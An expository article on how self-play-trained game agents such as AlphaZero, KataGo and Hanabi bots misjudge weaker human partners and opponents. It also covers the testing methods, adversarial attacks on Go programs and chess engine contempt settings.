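# How agents trained against equals misjudge weaker partners and overseers

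## What self-play teaches an agent to expect of the other player

In self-play, an agent learns by playing against, or together with, copies of itself. An agent here is any program that chooses actions, such as a chess engine, a robot's controller or a character in a video game. It starts with little more than the rules and plays many games, while a learning algorithm shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. Nobody has to supply examples of good play. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, count poker, Go, chess, StarCraft and Stratego among the method's successes, and point out that anyone with a simulator can generate as much training data as they like. The drawback they describe is that the agents a self-trained program meets later may behave very differently from the copies it practised on.

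When the newcomer is a person, they are often weaker than the program, since the best chess and Go programs are far stronger than any human. They also have human habits. A program that has only played its equal plans as if the other player were as strong as it is and would act as it would. This symmetry assumption comes from the training data rather than from a programmer. Calling it an assumption means only that certain numbers inside the program are right if the other player is a copy of it, and may be wrong otherwise.

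### How AlphaZero trains

The standard example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), which Silver, Hubert and colleagues described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a move prior, which is a probability for each legal move, and a value estimate, which predicts how the game will end on a scale from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to +1 (win).

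A tree search looks ahead from the current position by branching on each possible move, then on each reply. The documentation of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, describes the older form, minimax, which scores every position at the end of the look-ahead, assumes that White always picks the move leading to the highest score and Black the lowest, and works back to the current position. Pure minimax tries every move because a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack, according to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2026). AlphaZero instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which skips some moves. It runs a series of simulated games down the tree, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that have done well so far and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. It then averages the resulting value estimates. In chess, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared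 with Stockfish's 70 million.

In training, the same search with the same network picks the moves for both sides. After each game, the algorithm moves the network's value estimate for each position towards the actual result, and its prior towards the share of simulations that the search gave to each move. The improved network then plays the next games. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games, at 800 simulations a move. The finished program played 100 games against Stockfish without losing any.

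AlphaZero began by moving at random, so it has seen bad play, but only from an opponent that was equally bad at the time. Later training also discards the early games. KataGo, an open-source Go program trained in a similar way, learns from a moving window of recent data. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) reports that by the end of the main run, the window held about 22 million of the roughly 241 million positions generated. This procedure hardly ever pairs a strong player with a weak one.

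### The score in training and the score in use

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. This section follows *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) in writing S(π, ρ) for the expected total reward of policy π when its partner or opponent plays policy ρ. Self-play optimizes S(π, π), the score of a policy paired with itself, but when the policy plays with or against a person h, the score that matters is S(π, h).

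In a game with a shared reward, training raises S(π, π). In chess, one copy wins whatever the other loses, so S(π, π), averaged over both colours, is always zero and training cannot raise it. The algorithm instead looks for a changed policy π′ that beats the current one, S(π′, π) > 0, replaces π with π′, and repeats until it finds no further improvement. In both kinds of game, the second slot of S always holds a copy, never h.

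### Three places where the assumption sits

The clearest example is the agent's value estimate, which predicts results. It was learned entirely from games between equals, so a value of zero means the position is even if both sides play like the agent. Engines trained in other ways can report positions on the same assumption. Stockfish scales its evaluations so that a one-pawn advantage means a 50% chance of winning, using statistics from games of Stockfish against Stockfish. According to its documentation, even a position with a negative evaluation could end in a win against a weak opponent.

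The move prior also rests on this assumption. AlphaZero's network always views the board from the side of the player to move and uses the same set of outputs for both players, so its forecast of the opponent's reply is a forecast of what AlphaZero would do in the opponent's position. KataGo has an extra output that predicts the opponent's next move, but this doesn't solve the problem because the opponent in the training data is also KataGo. Wu uses that output only to stabilize training, never to choose a move.

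Then there is the search, which picks the other side's moves by the agent's own rule. At every position in the tree, whoever is to move, KataGo's search follows the candidate c with the highest value of

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c)),

where V(c) is the average value found below that move, from the point of view of the player making it, P(c) is the prior, N(c) counts the simulations already sent that way, and N is the total over all the candidates.

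An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the way the search handles a human mistake. The opponent has two replies, a sound one worth +0.1 to the opponent, with a prior of 0.98, and a blunder worth −0.8, with a prior of 0.02. After 100 simulations, 99 of them through the sound reply, the formula scores that reply at about 0.21 and the blunder at −0.69. The search will not try the blunder a second time until the total reaches roughly 6,900 simulations, so it values the position at about 0.09 in the opponent's favour. Against somebody who blunders here three times in ten, the opponent's true average is 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.17. The agent may well avoid this line because its search rates the line as worse for it, even though the line favours it against this opponent.

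A developer can change one of these places without changing the others. Lc0 (2023), the project behind an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, describes a contempt setting, where the user enters how much weaker or stronger the opponent is. The setting changes the value estimate but not the prior, and the search still finds tactics beyond the strength the user entered.

### A floor under the result

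In one class of games the symmetry assumption is safe, in a precise sense. A two-player zero-sum game is one in which each side's gain is the other's loss. For finite games of this kind John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928: there is a value v, and a policy π* (possibly one that randomises) such that

S(π*, h) ≥ v for every opponent h.

If the game is balanced, v is zero. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, a paper from 2022, explains that, in practice, a player who follows such a policy does not lose in expectation, whatever the opponent does.

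The theorem doesn't show how far above the floor the agent could have finished. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an essay on the chess site Lichess, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Choosing each option a third of the time is unexploitable, but it scores zero on average against everybody, including a child who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper against that child would earn 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round, though it would lose every round to anyone who noticed. In chess the missed opportunity is harder to see. Two moves may both lead to a theoretical draw, even though one leaves a club player with a single safe reply and the other leaves a position where any reply holds the draw. A perfect minimax player would value the two moves equally.

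*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) mentions that an agent can instead be trained to win by the largest margin against a fixed set of exploitable opponents. The second slot of S then holds something other than a copy of the agent, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Self-play does not always reach π*. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it provably converges to a Nash equilibrium (a pair of policies that neither side can improve on alone) in zero-sum games where both players see everything. In other games, such as poker, it can cycle and leave a policy that opponents easily exploit. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) adds that if a zero-sum game's only equilibrium requires randomising, a single network trained by naive self-play keeps cycling around it, and only the average of all its versions converges. In rock-paper-scissors,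 for example, a version that favours rock leads to one that favours paper, which leads to one that favours scissors. Even in chess, a network of finite size only approximates the equilibrium policy.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, an agent trained by self-play has no guarantee that it will score as well with a new partner as it did with its copy. MacQueen and Wright call the most it could lose its vulnerability. For two players, this is S(π, π), the agent's score with its copy, minus the lowest S(π, h) that any new partner h could cause. It is zero for equilibrium play in a two-player zero-sum game. In their counterexample, two players each pick a or b, and each earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. An agent that learned a with its copy scores 0 instead of 1 when it meets an agent that learned b, even though both learned good policies.

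### The same mistake in two small trees

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two small games. In each, the agent chooses left or right, and then a human chooses between the same two moves.

In the competitive game, the agent tries to maximise a number and the human tries to minimise it. The agent assumes the human will play optimally. It expects that if it goes left, the human will respond by going left, to the agent's disadvantage. It therefore goes right, where the human's best response would leave it with 3. The human mistakenly picks the other response, and the agent gets 7.

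In the shared-payoff game, both players receive the same number and want it to be high. The agent sees an 8 on the left, assumes the human will cooperate in reaching it, and goes left. The human again picks the wrong branch, and both players receive 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

In both games, the agent wrongly assumes that the other player will choose the best reply, but the effect of the mistake depends on the game. The planned 3 was a lower bound because an opponent trying to minimise the agent's score can only leave it unchanged or raise it by choosing another move. With a partner who is also trying to maximise the score, any other move can only leave it unchanged or lower it, so the planned 8 was an upper bound. Carroll and colleagues hypothesise that the guarantee in competitive games explains why programs that never met a human in training could still beat human experts at games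 such as Go and Dota. They then test the cooperative half of the hypothesis in a simplified version of the kitchen game Overcooked.

Self-play can also make an agent do worse in the competitive tree. Suppose that going left led to 2 after the human's best answer and 20 after a mistake (these leaves are not in the original figure). If the human errs with probability q, left is worth 2 + 18q and right is worth 3 + 4q, so left is better when q is above 1/14. An agent that expects an equally skilled opponent always goes right and gets 3 or 7. Nobody watching would call that a failure, which is probably why this loss draws less attention than a ruined soup.

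### Skill, conventions and unfamiliar situations

"The human did not do what a copy would have done" covers several different errors, and they call for different repairs.

One is overrating the other party's skill. Chess has a good yardstick for that, the Elo rating, a number for playing strength fitted so that the difference d between two players' ratings predicts the score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

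with a win counting 1 and a draw one half. A player 200 points ahead has d/400 = 0.5; 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. A hundred games should bring some 76 points. Self-play is the case d = 0, expected score 0.5, so an engine that calls a position level is out by about a quarter of a point per game if its opponent is in fact 200 points weaker. Ratings have limits as a measure. Stockfish's documentation warns that the gap between two players shifts with the time control, and that numbers from different pools of opponents are not comparable.

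Self-play also teaches an agent to expect its partner to share its conventions, which is separate from expecting the partner to be skilled. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints, Carroll and colleagues cite trained agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. No human would immediately read it that way. A Hanabi experiment in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) separates the effects of conventions from those of skill. It uses agents at levels 1 to 5, each scoring higher with its own copy than the level below does with its own. Paired with a copy, the higher levels fail on about 1% or less of the cards they play straight after a colour hint. When the hint comes from level 1, failures rise to 4.6% for level 2 and to 13.3% for level 5. Level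 1 also does better with another level 1 than with level 3, 4 or 5, which would not happen if only skill mattered.

An agent trained with a learned partner can come to depend on a convention as small as when the partner starts. In *When Will You Hand It Over?*, Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to take a parcel from a learned partner. In two training runs, it completed 95% and 90% of handovers with that partner, but 31% with scripted partners it had not trained with. When the researchers made the original partner start one second late, without changing its skill, success fell from 95% to 6% in one run and from 87% to 34% in the other. The robot and its partner shared a reward for finishing, so the partner had always started immediately, and the robot had learned when to expect the parcel. About half the training episodes used earlier versions of the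 partner, but this did not help because they all had the same timing.

The last error arises in situations that play between strong copies never produces. The network has no data on them, so its outputs can be wrong by any amount in either direction. In a competitive game, this is the error that threatens the guaranteed minimum result, because the minimax theorem covers every position, however it is reached, while a trained network is reliable only near positions it has practised. Training methods include steps meant to widen that range. KataGo gives about a quarter of its training turns a full-length search, and it starts those searches by mixing one part random noise with three parts of its move prior. Some odd moves get played as a result, but two equals then continue the game.

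A mistaken convention about timing can lead an agent into a state it rarely met in training, where it makes further errors. Khoshnazar and colleagues found that with the late partner, the robot's hand touched the parcel 30 cm from the usual handover point and already 42% closed. The robot had rarely dealt with that state in training, and it formed a stable grasp in 13% of attempts, compared with 99% before. Zhang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by varying the partner and the goals' locations independently in a small foraging task, where two agents must meet at the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with fixed goals failed when the goals moved. Agents trained by self-play over many locations coped with new ones but still did worse with a new partner.

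## Testing an agent with partners who are not its equals

Self-play pushes up an agent's score with its own copy, so that score can't reveal a mistaken expectation about anybody else. To find the mistake, a tester swaps the copy for other partners and measures how far the score falls. In a game with a shared reward, the full procedure produces five scores:

1. S(π, π), the agent with its copy.
2. S(π, π′), or cross-play, where π′ comes from a separate run of the same training method and has never met π.
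3. S(π, p), the agent with a human proxy p. The proxy is a program that imitates people, so the tester can run thousands of games with it.
4. S(π, h), the agent with real people.
5. S(π_p, p), the "gold standard", where π_p is an agent trained with that very proxy. It estimates the best score that any agent could reach with p.

If the agent scores lower in cross-play than with its copy, that suggests private conventions, because the two agents are about equally strong and a lack of skill can't explain why they fail together. The gap between the copy and the gold standard measures how much the partner's limits lower the score, since π_p is adapted to the proxy as well as training allows and still scores less. The gap between the gold standard and the agent's own score with p measures the loss from the agent's wrong expectation of its partner. Comparing the results for p and h shows how well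 the proxy stands in for people.

In an invented example, an agent scores 200 with a copy of itself and 90 with a proxy, and the gold standard is 130. Of the 110 points lost, 70 (200 − 130) come from the partner's limits, and a better agent could recover the other 40 (130 − 90). Without the gold standard, someone could blame the whole loss on either the agent or its human partners.

The split is only as accurate as the gold standard, which also comes from imperfect training. If a better algorithm scored 145 with the same proxy, the recoverable and unrecoverable shares would each be 55. So the recoverable share is at least 40, and the unrecoverable share is at most 70. There is no gold standard for real people, because an agent can't play millions of training games with them. Testers usually compare the agent's score with what two people achieve together instead.

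### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues set the pattern for this kind of test in 2019. In their simplified Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. The researchers recorded pairs of people, recruited online, in five kitchens:

| Layout | What makes it hard | Human games kept |
|---|---|---|
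| Cramped Room | The cooks easily collide in a small space | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook's position suits a different job | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks must get past each other on a circular route | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | The good strategy, passing onions over a counter, isn't obvious | 15 |

For each kitchen, the researchers split the games into two halves and trained a human model on each by behaviour cloning, which fits a network to predict the recorded person's next action. They used one model to train agents and kept the other as the proxy, the partner for the test. Only the gold-standard agents had trained with the proxy.

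Two of the agents trained without human data. One learned by ordinary self-play, and the other came from population-based training, in which three agents trained together and the worst were replaced with mutated copies of the best. The researchers compared these with an agent trained by reinforcement learning with the human model as its partner. In most kitchens, they started this agent in self-play and gradually switched its partner to the human model, because agents that began with a competent human model tended to let it do all the work. They also tested the human model itself as an agent.

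With the proxy, the self-play and population-trained agents scored far below their scores with their own copies, and they struggled to match even the cloned human model. The human-trained agent did much better and came closer to the gold standard. Part of the drop came from the partner's limits, since the gold standard was also lower than the self-play agents' scores with their copies.

The failures seemed to come from the symmetry assumption. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and it waited for its partner to deliver a soup from there while the partner was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the agents trained without human data usually expected traffic to move in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

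The researchers also tried planning programs in two of the kitchens. One computed a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, carried out its own first step, and replanned after seeing what the partner did. It scored very well when paired with itself but badly with the proxy, largely because it planned for a partner that moved optimally, and the proxy was much slower. A planner that used the proxy itself as its model of the partner did well. But when the planner used the other human model, trained on the other half of the data, the pair often got stuck in a loop and scored little or nothing. The loop lasted for the rest of the game because the planner and the proxy both chose their actions without randomness.

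In the user study, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one of three agents. The human-trained agent did better than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, though smaller than with the proxy. In some cases, people playing with this agent also did better than pairs of humans.

Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games that were broken or in which the person wasn't trying, often because they were blocking the agent to see what it would do. When the uncooperative games were included, the advantage over population-based training remained significant, but the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06). This is decent evidence for the direction of the effect, but its size with real people remains uncertain.

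The researchers also used the games with people to measure how well each policy predicted the human partner's next action, which is a nearly direct measure of the symmetry assumption. The self-play policies predicted people poorly, and the cloned models did reasonably well.

The benefit of training with the cloned model may have little to do with human data. The model acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so it may simply expose an agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since population-based training should also have widened the agent's experience, and planners can handle any situation but still did badly with the proxy. But a population of three similar agents doesn't offer much variety, and the researchers accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss.

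### Cross-play and Other-Play

Cross-play needs only a second training run, not the human recordings that Carroll and colleagues needed. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates what cross-play detects with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with a copy of itself. An agent from a separate run settles on its own choice among the nine, so the two agents match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. An agent that expects to meet a stranger should pull the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out.

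Their method, Other-Play, trains for this. A relabelling φ swaps things that the rules treat alike, such as the nine equal levers or the colours in Hanabi. Other-Play looks for the policy that maximises

the average of S(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings φ.

In each Hanabi training game, the two copies see the colours under different random relabellings, so a convention such as "red means discard" is useless.

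Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with each method, varying the network and the random seed. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their copies and 2.52 in cross-play. In one pairing, an agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play raised the cross-play average to 15.32, and to 22.07 when combined with an extra training task (predicting whether a card is playable). Scores with copies stayed at about 24, so someone looking only at those would have missed the improvement.

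Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, to play one game with each of two bots. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with a strong self-play bot. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Hu and colleagues call high cross-play a necessary condition, but high scores with such similar agents don't guarantee good play with people.

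### When people dislike a partner they score well with

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared the learned Other-Play bot with SmartBot, a hand-written program that follows common human conventions. After a practice game, 29 people played three games with each bot, without knowing which was which. The researchers expected the Other-Play bot to score higher and be the more popular partner.

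Scores with SmartBot and the Other-Play bot did not differ significantly, but people's preferences did. They favoured SmartBot on every question about trust, understanding, reliability and teamwork. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play bot, yet all three preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. One of them scored 70 points over three games with the Other-Play bot and 35 with SmartBot.

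Experienced players rated the Other-Play bot much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Some participants reported a low mental workload with the Other-Play bot, which could be mistaken for a good sign, but their comments suggest that the workload was often low because they had given up on working with it. One had watched it ignore several hints.

The same group followed up with a study of 241 people and eight bots, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). This time some learned agents were among the most popular, so people don't dislike learned partners as such. Those popular agents came from off-belief learning, which builds an agent in levels. Level 1 relies only on what the cards and hints literally reveal, and each later level assumes a partner from the level below.

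Excluding a bot that moved at random, the correlation between the team's score and the person's rating of the bot was only 0.20 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Scores from cross-play within a bot's own training method had a similar correlation with the ratings, at 0.23. Scores from cross-play with unrelated programs had almost no correlation with them, at 0.05.

Visible blunders seem to matter more to human partners than their effect on the score would suggest. Participants could click a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. Of the clicks on cards the bot played, 43% were for cards that were clearly unplayable given the information the bot already had. A developer who tracks only the score could miss what makes people stop trusting the agent.

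### A proxy built from 100,000 games

User studies are slow and hard to repeat, so good proxies for human players are valuable. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built Hanabi proxies from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the site hanab.live. They trained clones to imitate the human moves, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for drifting away from human behaviour. They keep the proxies on their own server, and entrants register an experiment in advance and get one run of 1,000 games, so nobody can tune an agent to the proxies. Entrants may train their agents on 3,079 released human games.

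These are average scores with the proxies, for a selection of agents:

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, no human data | 21.04 | not tested |
| Agent trained with a model cloned from the released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Model cloned from the released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Gold standard: agent trained with a model cloned from all the games | 22.59 | 18.80 |
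| The proxies with one another | 22.76 | 20.86 |

For two players, the self-play agent scores about 12 points below the gold standard. Strong self-play agents score about 24 with copies of themselves, so the partner's limits explain only a point or two of the loss. Nearly all of the loss is therefore recoverable, whereas most of it was not in the invented example. These proxies are good players with unfamiliar conventions, so the score provides little evidence of how an agent would cope with a weak partner.

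A gold standard is only an estimate. In the three-player column, the proxies did better with one another than the gold-standard agent did with them, so 18.80 can't be the best possible score. The researchers had trained that agent with a cloned model rather than with the final proxies.

Each agent also had to predict the moves in unseen human games. The cloned model predicted them best among the entries but was the worst partner. Off-belief learning predicted them less well but was the best two-player partner. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a varied population of partners, scored 14.01 with two players. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 language model with no special Hanabi training, scored 9.91 when the prompt described the human conventions and 5.43 when it didn't, over 100 games. With three players, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest among the entries, at 14.62.

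Dizdarević and colleagues checked their proxies against recorded games. The proxies gave hints about as often as people did and, in two-player games, picked the person's exact move 63% of the time. The researchers had not yet tested the proxies with live people, which they call the ultimate validation.

### How a test can mislead

A low score with a proxy may come from flaws in the proxy rather than in the agent. Cloned models learn from situations people got into, and they can play badly in others. Carroll and colleagues' models sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, so the researchers made a model act at random once it had been stuck for three timesteps. In Hanabi, the cloned three-player models scored zero in 71% of games with their own copies, compared with 0.27% after the extra training. A simple check is to pair the proxy with itself and compare its score with those of human pairs.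 In Overcooked, most of the models passed this check in the first three kitchens but scored well below human pairs in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so the proxy results for those two deserve less weight.

Proxies also tend to be more skilled than the people they represent. Carroll and colleagues discarded games in which a pair earned less than roughly what one person could earn alone, which removed the weakest players from both the training model and the proxy. In the Hanabi challenge, the released two-player games average 23.37 points and none is below 13, even though three mistakes end a game with a score of zero. Pairs on the site those games came from average 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). People often abandon online games once a perfect score is out of reach, according to *The Hanabi Challenge*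 (2019), which likely explains some of the difference. This is a serious flaw for anyone worried about weaker partners, because the data leaves those partners out.

An average can also hide differences between participants in a user study. Of the 29 people in the 2021 Hanabi study, 19 rated themselves as experienced, and they disliked the learned bot more than the others did, so a different mix would have given a different average. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports that two agents built with human data did better overall than human experts when playing with strangers. The agents tended to do better than the experts when the partner was a non-expert, but the experts had a clear lead when the partner was another expert. An overall average alone would have hidden this pattern, though it is only a trend because each group played few games.

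Participants also improve with practice during the study. In 2021, Siu and colleagues found that scores rose from the first three games to the next three, whichever bot came first. If everyone had played with the same bot second, practice would have raised that bot's scores. The researchers alternated the order, and in 2025 they also discarded the first of the four games with each bot.

People also adapt to the particular agent they play with. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept trying to take one route to the serving counter even when a person was blocking it, and people learned to keep clear. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why self-play looked less bad with people than with the proxy, which never adapts. It isn't obvious which result a tester should prefer, since someone who works with an agent every day will learn its habits but someone who meets it once won't. The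 Hanabi part of *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) gave each of 94 people two games with another person, two with a rule-based bot and two with a learned one. This provides a human comparison for every participant but leaves little time to learn any partner's habits.

### Are competitive games safe?

The minimax guarantee covers an equilibrium policy, which a trained network only approximates. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) measured how close the approximation is, using Go endgames that a separate program can solve exactly. They gave KataGo positions it could win with correct play and had it play them out against the solver. KataGo won 90.8% of the games in one set and all the games in an easier set. In some positions, it found a winning move after a short search but switched to a losing one after a longer search.

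A perfect opponent is unusual, however. To find out how badly an agent can do against any opponent, a tester can reverse the gold standard by holding the agent fixed and training an opponent to beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this to KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their adversary learned only from games against a frozen KataGo, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves. The adversary therefore searched without the symmetry assumption, which KataGo still made.

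The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, KataGo averaged about 0.03 − 0.97 = −0.94 per game, while an equilibrium player would average at least 0 over both colours. More search reduced KataGo's losses, but it still lost 72% of games when it searched ten million positions per move.

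The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so no set of Elo ratings can describe all of them. The adversary wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo then lets it capture. The trick also worked on other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to do it without a computer's help.

An ordinary club player who doesn't know the trick will still lose to KataGo. But the guarantee fails against someone who has searched for a weakness or read about one, even if that person is far weaker than the agent.

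Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had started a small share of self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The resulting networks beat the original adversary, but newly trained ones got through. One won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits (search simulations) per move, and 27% at 65,536 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. After the developer added more such positions, another adversary won 56% against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.
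- The researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries. It still lost 42% of games to the last one at 65,536 visits.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently, and trained it from scratch. An adversary adapted to it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

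It was easy to defend against a fixed attack, but not against an attacker who could train a new one. The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

Changing the network didn't remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause, because playing only an equal may discourage exploration. They haven't shown this directly, and they allow that a much deeper transformer or another design might behave differently. They suggest training against a wider range of attacks or using methods that maintain a population of different strategies. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed adversarial policies among the known ways to exploit KataGo.

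## Telling a chess engine how strong its opponent is

If a test shows that an agent overrates the other player, the simplest fix is to tell the agent how strong that player is. Chess programmers have long done this with a setting called contempt. A positive value makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself, and a negative value makes it treat the opponent as stronger. The idea predates AlphaZero, because minimax engines also make the symmetry assumption.

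### A draw that counts as slightly bad

The oldest kind of contempt changes only the score an engine gives a draw. Engines count advantages in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and normally score a draw as 0. If an engine rates its position at −20 and can draw by reaching the same position three times (threefold repetition), it will do so, because 0 is better than −20. That is sensible against an equal opponent. But against an opponent 270 Elo points weaker, the rating formula predicts that the engine will average about 0.83 points a game, so a draw, worth half a point, is about a third of a point below that average. With contempt set to 30, the draw scores −30, so the engine plays on.

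The search has to distinguish between the two sides when it scores a draw, because whatever one player loses by a draw, the other gains. According to *Draw Scoring*, the engine Rival counts a draw as the contempt value on one side's move and as minus that value on the other side's move.

### Too little and too much

In *The importance of contempt*, a thread on the programmers' forum TalkChess, Don recalls that Komodo, a leading engine of its day, nearly drew with a much weaker program at a tournament in Leiden because it had no contempt. Komodo rated its own position as slightly worse and would have accepted a draw by repeating moves, but the opponent avoided it. FlavusSnow, in *Stockfish's contempt value*, reports the same problem against human opponents. Stockfish played roughly 1,000 games a week on an internet chess server, and low-rated humans drew two or three of them by an early repetition.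 Beating such players added nothing to Stockfish's rating, while each draw lowered it by 8 points.

After Leiden, Don measured what contempt was worth. Versions of Komodo with different draw scores each played about 9,500 games against an opponent that a node limit held about 270 Elo points below them. The losses here follow from the other two columns:

| Score of a draw (centipawns) | Points won | Games drawn | Games lost |
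|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7% | 19.9% | 6.4% |
| −10 | 84.4% | 18.4% | 6.4% |
| −20 | 85.2% | 17.1% | 6.3% |
| −30 | 85.5% | 16.1% | 6.5% |
| −40 | 84.7% | 16.5% | 7.1% |

Down to a setting of −30, nearly all the draws that disappeared became wins. At −40, losses began to rise. The best setting gained about 29 Elo points over no contempt, with a margin of error of about 9 on each figure. Some contempt clearly helped, but the test doesn't settle whether −30 is better than −40.

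Don suggested a rule of thumb of one centipawn for every 10 Elo points of difference, and later said every 10 or 15. The setting has to fit the opponent, because Komodo lost 5 Elo points or more against an equal when its draw score was set to −10. Its developers still chose a default of 5 centipawns, which lost a point or two against equals, reasoning that most of Komodo's opponents were weaker.

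In the same thread, bob, who wrote the engine Crafty, warned that an engine that tries too hard to avoid a draw can easily lose instead. bob had found no good way to distinguish positions where every alternative to a draw loses from those with plenty of play left, where the engine takes the draw only because it rates the alternative slightly lower. The hardest cases were locked pawn structures, where a pawn advance avoids the draw but opens a path that the opponent is better placed to use. Don thought that contempt should decrease towards the end of the game, when the better player has fewer moves left to outplay the opponent, but had no success when trying it. rvida, who wrote the engine Critter, called contempt a gamble that earns a few points against much weaker opponents but can backfire badly against equals, and left it switched off.

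Crafty's author also ran a test of some 500,000 games in which the engine used the same contempt value against every opponent, and zero was the best value in early results. This is evidence against a fixed setting, but not against one that varies with the opponent's rating. Crafty normally adjusted its draw score to the opponent's rating, which it received through a command that its author had arranged to have added to a common chess interface.

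A fixed setting also makes an engine's strength harder to measure. In theory, it makes the engine do better against weak opponents and worse against strong ones, and a single Elo rating can't show both effects. In *Contempt and the ELO model*, Kryukov therefore gives each engine on a rating list a slope as well as a rating, to show how its results change with the rating gap between it and its opponent.

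### Stockfish's contempt, 2012 to 2021

Costalba (2012), in *Dev Builds » 20121005-0628*, gave Stockfish the basic version, which changed only the score of draws by repetition and by the fifty-move rule (fifty moves each without a capture or pawn move). The default was zero.

Five years later, Nicolet (2017), in *Dev Builds » 20171205-0625*, judged this inadequate. In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the strongest programs stayed in a complicated middlegame when they were slightly worse, rather than forcing a drawn endgame. Stockfish needed something that took effect long before a repetition occurred.

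The new version changed the evaluation instead of the draw score. A forum member called syzygy later described how it worked in *Stockfish no longer has contempt*, the same TalkChess thread as Birchfield (2021). At the time, Stockfish gave each position a middlegame score and an endgame score, then averaged them with weights that depended on the stage of the game. Contempt added a bonus for Stockfish's side, twice as large in the middlegame score as in the endgame score. A repetition still counted as 0, but a level position now scored above 0 when the board was full of pieces and close to 0 when little material was left. The effect of contempt therefore faded over the game, as Don had wanted, and this approach worked in Stockfish.

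Over 20,000 games, Stockfish beat Stockfish 7, an older version, by 121 Elo points without contempt and by 154 with contempt at 40. Contempt raised its expected score from about 67 to 71 points per hundred games.

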